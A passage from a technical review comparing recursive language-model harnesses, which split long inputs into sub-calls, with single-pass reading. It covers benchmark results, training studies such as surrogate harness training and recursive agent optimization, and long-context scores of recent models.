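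The scoring exaggerates the contrasts because an answer counts only if the whole set is right. Suppose a system judges each of the 15 conflicting memos independently and never adds a wrong one. Raising its chance of finding each memo from about 95% to about 99.4% would then raise its score from 44% to 92%.

The memo-conflict task suggests that splitting an input can work even when its chunks depend on each other. The contradictions appear only between memos, so a worker that judged each memo separately would find none. But each memo reduces to a few short facts, such as who teaches a course and when, which can be collected without knowing which ones will conflict. mini-swe-agent put these facts in a table, checked every claim with a local script, and got every set right at half the cost of a single pass. The RLM reached 92% but cost over twelve times as much as mini-swe-agent.

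The program pairs were harder to reduce. According to Pham and colleagues, the RLM used sub-calls to infer each program's purpose and then grouped the programs accordingly. One program counts the values in a list that are at least as large as a target, and a near copy counts only strictly larger values. A short description such as "counts large values" puts both in one group and discards the difference that matters. The RLM reached the final comparison with too many candidates and little budget left. Each run had a limit of 3 million tokens, so some of its failures may be runs that never finished.

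*Recursive Agent Harnesses* attributes coding agents' low scores on OOLONG to matching patterns instead of judging each entry. Here, however, a coding agent without sub-calls beat the RLM by 8 points at about a seventeenth of the cost. It probably didn't reason about every entry either, since it cost less than a third as much as a single pass. Good rules may be enough for many of the questions, or the model may have recognised the public dataset, as Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

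### Strong and weak models on the same tasks

On the same task, splitting the input can help one model and hurt another. On program tracing, the RLM lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score from 94% to 76% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 28% to 0%, but raised GLM-5.3's from 38% to 58% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 0% to 14%. Across the four new tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average score fell from 60.0% to 53.5% with the RLM, while GLM-5.3's rose from 9.5% to 27.0%.

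Pham and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to gain more from a harness. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that scores zero in a single pass can't score lower with a harness. But a low single-pass score does not guarantee a large gain. Kimi-K2.6 went from 0.0% to 0.5% as an RLM, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 10.0% to 10.5%.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, which two of the RLM's three inventors co-wrote, provides a second comparison of this kind. It reports scores for two open models on eight benchmarks before any training for the RLM. The "code only" column gives scores for a system that keeps the text in a variable but can't make sub-calls.

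| Benchmark | Input, tokens | Qwen3.8-27B, single pass | Code only | RLM | Qwen3-30B, single pass | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLongBench | 31,000 | 58.2 | 29.8 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 25.6 |
| LongReason | 118,000 | 69.1 | 79.6 | 85.3 | 63.1 | 44.6 |
| Real OOLONG | 175,000 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 278,000 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| CorpusQA | 451,000 | 28.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
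| LooGLE-v2 | 675,000 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 456 million | 0.0 | 34.7 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| CTC-Bench | 32,000–1 million | 7.9 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Qwen3.8-27B gained on six of the eight benchmarks when run as a recursive language model (RLM). The older Qwen3-30B lost on five, including drops of 16 to 27 points on LongReason, LooGLE-v2 and ExpertLongBench. Both models had the same tasks and texts, so the task alone does not determine whether a model gains or loses.

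This can be reconciled with the finding that weaker models gain more if the gain depends on two separate skills. A model has to program well enough to run the reading, which Qwen3-30B apparently did not, and read long prompts poorly enough to have room for improvement, which GPT-5.6-sol often did not. Qwen3.8-27B is in between. This explanation is a guess from a handful of models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't fit it well, since it gained 15 points in mini-swe-agent and almost nothing as an RLM.

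Input length again predicts little about the gain. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was 16 points on LongReason at 118,000 tokens and 7 points on LooGLE-v2 at 675,000. Results on the longest inputs may also overstate the RLM's advantage, because the single pass used YaRN, which lets a model accept longer inputs than it was trained on, often with some loss of accuracy. The BrowseComp-Plus collection was far too large for any context window.

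### Dense tasks and natural documents

CTC-Bench, which Singhal and colleagues published in 2026, tests dense reasoning over a whole collection. The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B covered five of the benchmark's tasks (Outlier, Absence, Grouping, Contradiction and QDMatch), with 535 questions in total. The RLM scored 19.1, compared with 7.9 for the single pass and 12.4 for code alone. Pi, a coding agent that can start sub-agents but can't call them from inside a program, scored 1.0.

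This ordering supports the argument that loops of sub-calls matter most when the answer depends on many separate judgements. But the average combines 32,000-token Absence and Grouping inputs with million-token Outlier and Contradiction inputs, so density and length rise together in part of the test. The best of these systems also failed on most of the benchmark.

Results on natural documents are mixed. On real OOLONG, the RLM gained 12.6 points over a single pass with Qwen3.8-27B on 577 questions, nearly five standard errors if the questions were independent. All of the gain came from sub-calls, since code alone scored no better than a single pass. This is consistent with keyword searches working poorly on *Critical Role* transcripts. In earlier tests of RLMs on these transcripts, GPT-5-mini improved but GPT-5 gained almost nothing.

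On CorpusQA, which here consists of questions about real-estate documents, the RLM gained 20 points and code without sub-calls gained slightly more. Sub-calls were apparently unnecessary once a program could reach the documents. They also added almost nothing on LooGLE-v2, which tests long-range dependencies in real texts. Pi scored 61.6 on LooGLE-v2, 10 points above the RLM, perhaps because an agent that reads passages into its own context can consider them together.

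Among the eight, ExpertLongBench most clearly favors a single pass. Its tasks require long pieces of expert writing, which are scored with checklists, and its inputs of about 31,000 tokens fit easily in one window. Moving a document to a variable doesn't help when the model needs most of it in view to write. The RLM scored 5 points below the single pass with Qwen3.8-27B and 27 points below it with Qwen3-30B. With code alone, Qwen3.8-27B scored 28 points below the single pass.

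These results agree with *SagaScale*, where a single pass did better than an agent on novels that fit in the context window, and with the tests by Dou and colleagues, where the RLM had large losses on tax law and airline fees. The *Critical Role* transcripts are also natural language, so these results don't show that natural language itself is the obstacle. The transcripts divide into many small events that a sub-call can recognise separately, while one clause of a tax law may change the meaning of another.

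### Long reasoning with a short input

LongCoT-mini's problems have short inputs, so it tests the RLM's tools apart from the difficulty of reading long inputs. Each problem contains many interdependent sub-problems, and a model has to carry results from one to the next. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-5.2's scores by subject, with and without "hints", their term for the advice on splitting up the work.

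| Method | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Single call, hints | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM gained most on logic and chess but lost on mathematics and computer science. The two large gains probably come from its use of code, because a program can search through moves or check every constraint exactly, whereas a model that reasons in words easily loses track of the board. By the same reasoning, however, the RLM should also have gained on computer science.

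The hints instructed the root to leave the solving to sub-calls. The root was to have one sub-call copy out the problem as a list of steps, noting which steps depended on which. It then had to send each step to a sub-call once that step's inputs were ready, check and store the answer, and pass it word for word to the steps that needed it. It also had to delete any code it found itself writing to solve a step. With these instructions, the RLM's scores on mathematics and computer science rose above those of the single call without hints, so the losses came largely from how GPT-5.2 used the tools.

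Zhang and colleagues say that the RLM with hints beats the base model in all five subjects, but this holds only when the base model is called once without hints. With similar hints, the single call scored 37.0 on mathematics, 5 points above the RLM. With each method's better prompt in each subject, the RLM wins in four of the five.

The hints also include a warning that "just think harder in the REPL" scores about 0%, so the researchers apparently wrote them after watching runs fail on these problems. A user with a new type of problem would have no such advice.

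### Which predictors hold up

Tasks that code can solve fall into two groups. In the first, code can do everything. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* gives the examples of MRCRv2, in which a system has to reproduce the right one of several similar passages, and GraphWalks, in which it follows links in a graph. Context offloading is enough for these tasks, without sub-calls. In the second group, a model has to make a short judgement about each piece before code can finish the task, as with the labels in OOLONG or the facts in the memos.

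The second situation explains more of the results than length, density or cross-chunk dependence does alone. Each sub-call must be able to reduce its piece to a short note without knowing what the other pieces contain, and the notes together must determine the answer. Memos meet this requirement but the descriptions of programs do not, although both tasks need nearly the whole input and require comparisons across it. However, this predictor is easier to apply once the results are known. Before the experiment, someone might reasonably have expected programs to be the easier of the two because a computer can run them.

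| Possible predictor of a gain | Evidence for it | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is long | In the GPT-5 sweep, the RLM leads above about 16,000 tokens, and gains are large when the input exceeds the window | At around 128,000 tokens, effects range from +48 to −42 points with one model |
| The answer needs most of the input | GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-sol gain on OOLONG, and GPT-5.6-sol gains nothing on LongBench-v2 | Program pairs fall from 44 to 2, and GPT-5-mini loses on synthetic OOLONG |
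| The question has little cross-chunk dependence | Splitting hurts on the masked-speaker task, tax and airline rules, and program tracing | Memo conflicts rise from 44 to 92, and the 8B RLM loses proportionally as much on single-document questions as on multi-step ones |
| Code can finish the job from short notes on each piece | Memo conflicts, OOLONG-Pairs and synthetic OOLONG | GPT-5-mini loses on synthetic OOLONG, where counting labels should be enough |
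| The model programs well but reads long prompts badly | Qwen3.8-27B gains on six of eight benchmarks, Qwen3-30B loses on five, and GPT-5.6-sol loses on average over four tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash gains 15 points in a coding agent but only 0.5 as an RLM |

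## Studies that train models to read recursively

Most tests so far have used models that were not trained in the harness being tested. Developers train models on long prompts and conversations, but much less on writing programs that call other models, and many models do this badly at first. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, about a third of Qwen3.8-27B's runs as an RLM used up all 40 turns. Results from prompting alone may therefore understate what recursive reading can do. If the recursive reader is trained on tasks like those in the test, the single-pass reader should be too, so that the comparison is fair.

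### The first trained models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to act as the root model in an RLM. They first ran the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B as the root on LongBench-Pro, a collection of long-document tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. They kept 1,000 of these runs and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the root. They didn't train it on the sub-calls because answering a question about a short text is close to what an ordinary model already does. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the untrained one in the same harness by a median of 28.3% across their four main benchmarks. It was also more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

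That gain is over an untrained RLM, so it doesn't show whether the trained model beats a single pass. Zhang and colleagues also report that the small model approaches single-pass GPT-5 on three tasks, but GPT-5 scores near zero on two of the four benchmarks, which makes it easy to match there. On short documents, Xu and colleagues found that RLM-Qwen3-8B did worse than a single pass by ordinary Qwen3-8B on all seven question sets.

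Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, making the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen3-4B as an RLM on MRCRv2, with inputs of 64,000 tokens and two similar passages to tell apart. Its score also rose on inputs of a million tokens with eight such passages. A short program can solve this task at any length, so the result shows that a small model can learn to write such a program, but it shows little about reading through sub-calls.

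### Familiar inputs for every call

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) proposes an explanation for why such training might carry over to longer inputs. The paper hypothesises that a good harness turns an unfamiliar task into calls that each receive a familiar kind of input, one the model can handle reliably even if the exact text was not in its training data. The researchers call such inputs "locally in-distribution". For example, a list of 6,000 questions may be far longer than anything the model has trained on, but a batch of 20 from that list looks like a batch from a shorter one.

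With scores from 0 to 1, their argument gives a lower limit on the test score:

test score ≥ 1 − *e*(training) − *e*(root) − *e*(execution)

Here *e*(training) is the shortfall on the training tasks, *e*(root) is how much the root's choice of program changes on the test tasks, and *e*(execution) is how much the results of the same program change. With values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the test score is at least 0.75. The formula adds up the possible losses, but only experiments can show whether they are small.

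Yang and colleagues trained two small models of the same design on the same worked solutions to nested arithmetic problems, varying only the text visible to each. One was given the whole solution so far, and the other only the part belonging to the current subproblem. On solutions of up to 595 tokens, the longest in training, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. On solutions 25% to 50% longer, the model given only the current subproblem scored 99.3% and the other 24.5%. At more than five times the training length, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%, the latter about what guessing a digit would give. The model given only the current subproblem was less accurate at that length because some subproblems were longer than any in training. The study did not test the models on reading documents.

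### Short training inputs, long test inputs

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* tests the hypothesis on reading tasks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the RLM, they trained only the root. In one training run on OOLONG, the root split a list of 787 questions into batches of 20, had sub-calls label them, and counted the labels, using 41 sub-calls. On a test list of 6,374 questions, it wrote essentially the same program, as the researchers had hoped, and used 321 sub-calls.

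The appendix includes a single-pass Qwen3-30B trained on the same short tasks, a control that most studies of recursive reading lack. Each cell below gives the score on the long version of a task before and after training on all six tasks together. In Ada-LEval, the model picks the accepted answer to a question from a long list of candidates.

| Task | Test input, tokens | Single pass | Code only | RLM |
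|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 2–4 million | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | 256,000–1 million | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro | 256,000 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 262,000 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 33,000 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.18 / 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 128,000 | 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.46 |

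MRCRv2 and GraphWalks inputs mostly exceed the model's normal window, so the other four tasks are the fairer test. On those four, the untrained RLM averaged 0.25 and the untrained single pass 0.29. After the same short training, the RLM averaged 0.55 and the single pass 0.33. This reversal is the best evidence that prompting alone understates the benefit of recursive reading.

The recursive reader's lead varies by benchmark. On LongBench-Pro, which mixes more than 20 types of task, it is 3 points on 115 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single-pass model was also at a disadvantage in the OOLONG length tests, because its prompt asked for only the answer and the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning. It had to tally thousands of labels without writing anything down. A single-pass model free to reason at length might have gained more from the training.

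Training mostly improved the root's programs. In the runs trained on OOLONG alone, the sub-calls' accuracy at labelling the questions in long lists rose only from 82% to 84%. A program learned in training can still fail if its sub-calls return wrong results, as happened with the coding agent Pi. Pi learned to ask a sub-agent how many lines had each of two labels, although the file contained no labels. The sub-agent reported 12 and 1 for a training file, which happened to produce the right answer, but it reported the same counts for a test file eight times as long, and that answer was wrong.

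The researchers also tested whether training on one subject transferred to another. In one experiment, they trained the RLM to rank tweets by whether they hinted at an accusation or some other stance, then asked it to rank conversations with AI systems by the error the AI had made. The root model used the same program for both tasks, making one sub-call per document to get a score from 1 to 10 and then sorting the documents by score. The prompts included hints about the task, which probably helped.

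The model trained on the six short tasks also improved at ranking maths problems by solution technique, although none of those tasks involves ranking. Its score rose from 0.12 to 0.30 as an RLM, and from 0.22 to 0.23 in a single pass. But training on one task doesn't reliably help with another. Training on GraphWalks alone raised the RLM's GraphWalks score to 0.96 and left its OOLONG score at 0.32.

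### Strong and weak models on eight benchmarks

The researchers then used the eight benchmarks on which they had compared untrained Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives average scores with and without BrowseComp-Plus, whose inputs are too long for a single pass.

| System | Qwen3-30B, all eight | Without BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.8-27B, all eight | Without BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
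| Single pass, untrained | 22.6 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 34.8 |
| RLM, untrained | 15.3 | 17.2 | 46.1 | 43.4 |
| RLM, trained on six short tasks | 22.3 | 24.3 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RLM, trained on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 27.6 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
| RLM-27B | – | – | 58.5 | 57.6 |

Without training, the harness lowered the weaker model's score by 7.3 points and raised the stronger model's by 15.6. Leaving out BrowseComp-Plus reduces the stronger model's gain to 8.6 points. The stronger model still scored higher with a single pass on ExpertLongBench and on OBLIQ-Bench, which requires rankings by a property not stated in the documents.

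For Qwen3-30B, training did little more than recover the points lost by reading recursively without training. Excluding BrowseComp-Plus, the better of the first two trained versions leads the untrained single pass by 1.7 points. A third version, trained on about 20 kinds of task, averaged 31.6 on the six benchmarks outside its training mixture, compared with 30.1 for the single pass.

Training on the same six tasks also changed the two models' behavior differently. Qwen3-30B made sub-calls in 50% of its runs before training and 36% after, as it came to rely more on plain code. Qwen3.8-27B increased its sub-calls from 87 to 214 per run. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already tries, so a model that rarely delegates well has few chances to learn to do so. The strength of the base model therefore seems to predict both how well the harness works before training and what training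 adds.

### Practice with fake sub-calls

RLM-27B, the best system in the table, learned from artificial tasks. For each of the eight benchmarks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some questions from a separate part of the benchmark and a few recorded RLM runs. Claude had to propose a program that would solve the task, then build an artificial task with different content that the same program would solve. The researchers call this method surrogate harness training.

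Because the aim is to train the root, the sub-calls can be simulated. For BrowseComp-Plus, a script generated a small fictional world with about 5,900 people and 7,000 works of art, music and so on, and wrote about 21,000 encyclopedia pages on it. One question asks for a musical work about a celestial event, by a composer who was born in June and attended the Naroumont Academy for Girls. When the root passes a page to a sub-call, another script immediately returns the relevant facts. To imitate a real model, it ignores any document after the eighth and gets 3% to 13% of its judgements wrong. With RLM-27B, an average run took 96 seconds on these tasks and 240 seconds on the real benchmark. Sub-calls were also simulated for two other benchmarks, ExpertLongBench and OBLIQ-Bench.

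The researchers collected 8,015 successful root runs on the artificial tasks, plus 1,465 sub-calls for one benchmark, and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them. This raised its average as an RLM from 46.1 to 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9%. Turns per run fell from 18.4 to 6.5, token use fell by about half, and the share of runs that made sub-calls rose from 43% to 97%. The trained model overtook the single pass on ExpertLongBench, with a score of 71.2, but remained slightly below it on OBLIQ-Bench, with 15.2.

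The gains look less general than the average suggests. RLM-27B gained 0.1, 4.8 and 1.7 points over the untrained RLM on BrowseComp-Plus, LongReason and OBLIQ-Bench, where no test question shares a run of 13 words with the artificial tasks. On the other five benchmarks, where the artificial tasks reuse some or all of the questions' wording, it gained 18.5 points on average. The documents and answers were new, so the test itself did not leak into training. The benchmarks with shared wording may simply be those with a few fixed question types, where one good program works for every question. LongReason also had little room to improve on 85.3. Even so, RLM-27B seems to have learned methods for known kinds of task more than a general skill at dividing up reading. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the artificial tasks with knowledge of the target tasks.

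They did not train a single-pass model on the artificial tasks, so the scores of 58.5 for RLM-27B and 30.5 for the single pass compare a trained system with an untrained one. The control on the six short tasks suggests that a single pass would have gained less from training, but that control used the weaker model and different training. On ExpertLongBench, where inputs fit easily in the context window, training might also have taught a single-pass model to fill in the checklist and leave unsupported fields empty.

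Such a control would take a lot of compute. Some of the artificial inputs run to 8.5 million characters, too long for any single pass here, while the researchers trained the root on sequences of 32,768 tokens. The main advantage of recursive reading may be that models can practice on short pieces, which takes less compute. Testing this would require using the same training budget for ordinary long-context reading. Methods for that already exist, such as the reinforcement learning in *LongRLVR* (2026).

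### Four tasks in a row

The researchers also used RLM-27B to test whether training can teach deeper recursion, which had hurt the untrained Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG. They built chains of four tasks from a pool of 87. The model saw each new task only after answering the previous one correctly, and it had two attempts at each. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the pool's tasks when they weren't chained. If success on one task didn't affect the next, it should have finished at least 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the chains.

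RLM-27B finished 55.2% of 2,000 four-task chains when it worked through each chain in one growing history. The researchers then gave it a function that passes the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM and told it to use the function, and the share fell to 47.2%. Next, they trained it on chains of simple invented tasks, such as adding up entries in a ledger, with each solution ending in a hand-over. After this training, it finished 77.5% of the real chains.

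The hint caused more failures on the first task, before any hand-over took place. RLM-27B failed that task in 336 chains with the hint and 86 without it. Among chains that got past the first task, it finished 57% with the hint and 58% without, so untrained recursion made almost no difference there. After training, the figure was 82%.

Some of that rise may come from practice with the rules of the chain, since the researchers had no version trained on chains without handing tasks over. The trained version also received a line listing the tasks it had already solved. The same training lowered plain Qwen3.8-27B from 19.3% to 9.9%. Handing over the remaining tasks does little for a model that can't solve them one at a time.

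### Training the sub-agents too

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained every level of the system together and compared it with a single agent that also received training. One model plays all the roles, and each copy earns its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × share of its sub-tasks that succeeded

With λ at 0.4, a copy that solves its task and sees half of its sub-tasks succeed receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful sub-tasks instead of the share, the model launched large numbers of sub-agents on easy, pointless jobs, and its success rate collapsed.

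Their reading test used the *Critical Role* transcripts from OOLONG, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 650 questions, the recursive agent scored 32.0 and the single agent 20.3. The recursive agent led by 10 to 13 points at each of three average transcript lengths, from 55,000 to 175,000 tokens. However, the single agent searched the text with code instead of reading it in a single pass. It learned to do this because both agents trained with a 32,000-token window, too small for any of the transcripts. It still did this in the test, where its window was large enough to hold everything. On the transcripts averaging 55,000 tokens, it used about 12,000 tokens per question in total.

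A real single pass might have been a stronger baseline than the trained single agent. On transcripts of about 175,000 tokens, the recursive agent scored 24.9 and the trained single agent scored 12.9. Qwen3-30B, a close relative of the model in this experiment, scored 18.7 at that length in an untrained single pass. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that the gain over a single pass is nearer 6 points than 12.

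On questions where both agents earned some credit, the recursive agent used about 325,000 tokens per question and the single agent about 15,000. To test whether extra attempts could close the gap in scores, Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 attempts, which use roughly as many tokens as one recursive run. Even when they counted only the best attempt, which requires knowing the right answer, the score was 29.1. They also ran the single-agent model in Chain of Agents, which scored 20.3. More computing alone doesn't explain the recursive agent's gain, though they didn't give the extra computing to a model that reads the whole transcript in either test.

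The agents could nest sub-agents more than one layer deep on these transcripts, but nearly all successful runs used a single layer. Training led agents to nest more deeply in a crafting game, where making one item requires making others first. The recursive agent solved 88% of the hardest tasks, compared with 20% for a single agent whose context window was large enough for every task. When both solved one of these tasks, the recursive agent used a seventh as many tokens, because the single agent had to reread its whole history at every step.

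Gandhi and colleagues also trained both agents to answer questions by finding one relevant email in an inbox. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

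## Long-context performance of released models and products

Many of the comparisons with single-pass reading used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a window of 272,000 tokens. Newer models accept about a million tokens. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists that size for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* report the same size for those models.

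The larger windows allow a fair comparison with some baselines that previously had to truncate their input. The 385,000-token *Critical Role* transcript and the 900,000-token code repository from one of the CodeQA runs now each fit in one call. The BrowseComp-Plus inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens still don't fit. The available scores for how well the new models read inputs that do fit come mostly from two tests, MRCR v2 and GraphWalks.

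### One reply among eight

LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) as a test in which the model reads a long invented conversation where a user repeats a request, and then has to reproduce one particular reply. For example, if the user asks eight times for a poem about the same animal, the model might have to reproduce the fifth poem. The replies to the repeated request are called needles. With eight needles, a model that picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Its score would be a little higher, because scoring is based on how closely the output matches the right text, which allows partial credit.

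The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemma 4 31B*, LLM Stats, and the news site Aigazine. Aigazine does not give a needle count for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Needles | Input, tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 128,000 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 128,000 (average) | 13.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 128,000 (average) | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 128,000 (average) | 84.9 |
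| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 1 million | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 1 million | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 512,000–1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 512,000–1 million | 96.3 |

GPT-5's 95.2%, though close to GPT-6 Astra's scores, comes from a much easier version of the test, with two needles instead of eight and a shorter input. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are fairer to compare because OpenAI reports both at the same lengths with the same number of needles. On the longest inputs, a perfect harness could have added 26.2 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score but only 3.7 to GPT-6 Astra's. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, it could add nothing to GPT-6 Astra's score.

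Smaller open models still score poorly. Google DeepMind reports 25.4% for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model in the same family, on inputs several times shorter than most current models' context windows. Gemma 3 27B did about as well as guessing, but it ran without extended reasoning, so some of its successor's gain of more than 50 points may come from reasoning rather than better reading.

OpenAI does not specify whether its models could use tools on MRCR, although it labels one test in the same set of results "no tools" and another "w/ tools". The omission matters because a short program can solve the task. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, so a user who chooses a cheaper setting may get a lower score.

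### Following links through a long list

GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between the nodes of a graph. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, the model starts at one node and follows links outwards for a set number of steps. If every node links to three others, taking two steps requires finding three links and then nine more that could be anywhere in the list. In the Parents version, the model names every node that links to a given one.

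LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* collects scores for inputs above 128,000 tokens. Agentpedia, a website about coding tools, reports scores from Anthropic's system card at two input lengths. The Gemini 4 scores and the GPT-6 Astra score come from Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

| Model | Version | Input, tokens | Score |
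|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | BFS | above 128,000 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BFS | above 128,000 | 61.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | BFS | above 128,000 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | BFS | 256,000 / 1 million | 85.9 / 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | BFS | 256,000 / 1 million | 91.1 / 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 71.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | not given | 84.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | not given | 96.2 |
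| Gemini 4 Neon | not given | 256,000–1 million | 95.2 |

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. The Hindustan Times attributes the 84.2% to "Gemini 4 Astra", but almost certainly means Argon.

Scores depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents and 79.4 on BFS. A score reported without its version is therefore hard to compare with others, and Gemini 4 Carbon's apparent 24-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is meaningful only if Google tested both models in the same way.

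GPT-6 Astra returned the right passage nearly every time on MRCR but scored only 71.8 on GraphWalks, so a model can be almost perfect at finding a passage and much worse at combining many of them. The GraphWalks score also suggests that Astra had no code tool, since a strong programming model could solve the task with a few lines of Python. Qwen3-30B, a far weaker model, scored 98 at similar lengths after training as an RLM. If Google's models also worked without tools, the best single-pass scores are now nearly as high.

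### How fast the errors grow

In theory, splitting the input helps when the log loss of a single pass grows faster than the input length. If we treat the scores as probabilities of success, the newer models meet this condition on only one of the two tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's log loss rose from 0.089 to 0.304, a factor of 3.4, when the input length doubled between OpenAI's two MRCR ranges. Splitting long inputs could help. If the model handles each half of a long conversation correctly 91.5% of the time, it gets both halves right about 84% of the time, compared with 73.8% when it reads the whole conversation at once.

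When the GraphWalks input grew fourfold, Mythos 5's log loss rose by a factor of 2.5, from 0.093 to 0.231. Opus 4.8's log loss grew by almost the same factor. If Mythos 5 read a million-token graph in four quarters and scored 91.1% on each, it would get all four right about 69% of the time, compared with 79.4% when it reads the whole graph at once. Splitting would lower accuracy further in practice, because a path often runs from one quarter into another.

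These estimates are rough, since both tests give partial credit and neither divides cleanly into smaller versions of the same task. They also apply only when model calls do all the reading, because a program that parses the list of links doesn't get less accurate as the list gets longer.

### The same model with and without a harness

A high score on MRCR does not guarantee a high single-pass score on information-dense tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR with inputs of at least 256,000 tokens. On the memo-conflict task of Pham and colleagues, with inputs about half that length, it scored 44% in a single pass and 92% as a recursive language model (RLM).

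OOLONG gives the best view of how the gap between single-pass and RLM scores has changed, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 50 of its questions at about 130,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 44 in a single pass and 56 as an RLM, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64 and 78. The newer model's single pass beat the older RLM, but the RLM's lead over a single pass went from 12 points to 14. The samples are so small that the true lead could have shrunk or grown by quite a lot, and the two models probably did not answer the same questions.

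A stronger model can make an old harness unnecessary, but harnesses can still help on some tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent mini-swe-agent averaged 68% across the four new tasks that Pham and colleagues built, compared with 60% for a single pass. All of that gain came from the memo task, and the single pass was ahead by 8 points on average on the other three. Results with other recent models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, vary as much.

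The launch material for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families compares harnesses on other kinds of work. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in OpenAI's harness, at $19,000. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. On the coding test SWE-sweep, Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 12.8% in mini-SWE, a simple harness, and 39.0% in Antigravity, its own coding product.

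Both differences are large, so the harness clearly still matters for strong models. But each comparison is between two harnesses, on tasks where the model has to act over many steps. Neither measures the effect of dividing up a document that the model could read in one pass.

However, some harness features make up for a weakness that a later model no longer has. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that gave them extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone.

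### Longer answers

Newer models can also write longer responses. This matters for OOLONG-Pairs, where answer length largely explains GPT-5's near-zero score in a single pass. At roughly ten tokens per pair, a list of 8,515 pairs takes about 85,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Gemini 4 Neon is limited to 64,000 in a standard response, though NDTV Profit reports that it can produce up to a million in the background.

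The near-zero score may therefore no longer hold for a model that writes out the whole list. But at Neon's price of $15 per million output tokens, writing the list alone would cost about $1.28, while GPT-5's RLM runs on this benchmark cost $0.33 on average, including reading the input.

### Compaction, notes and subagents in products

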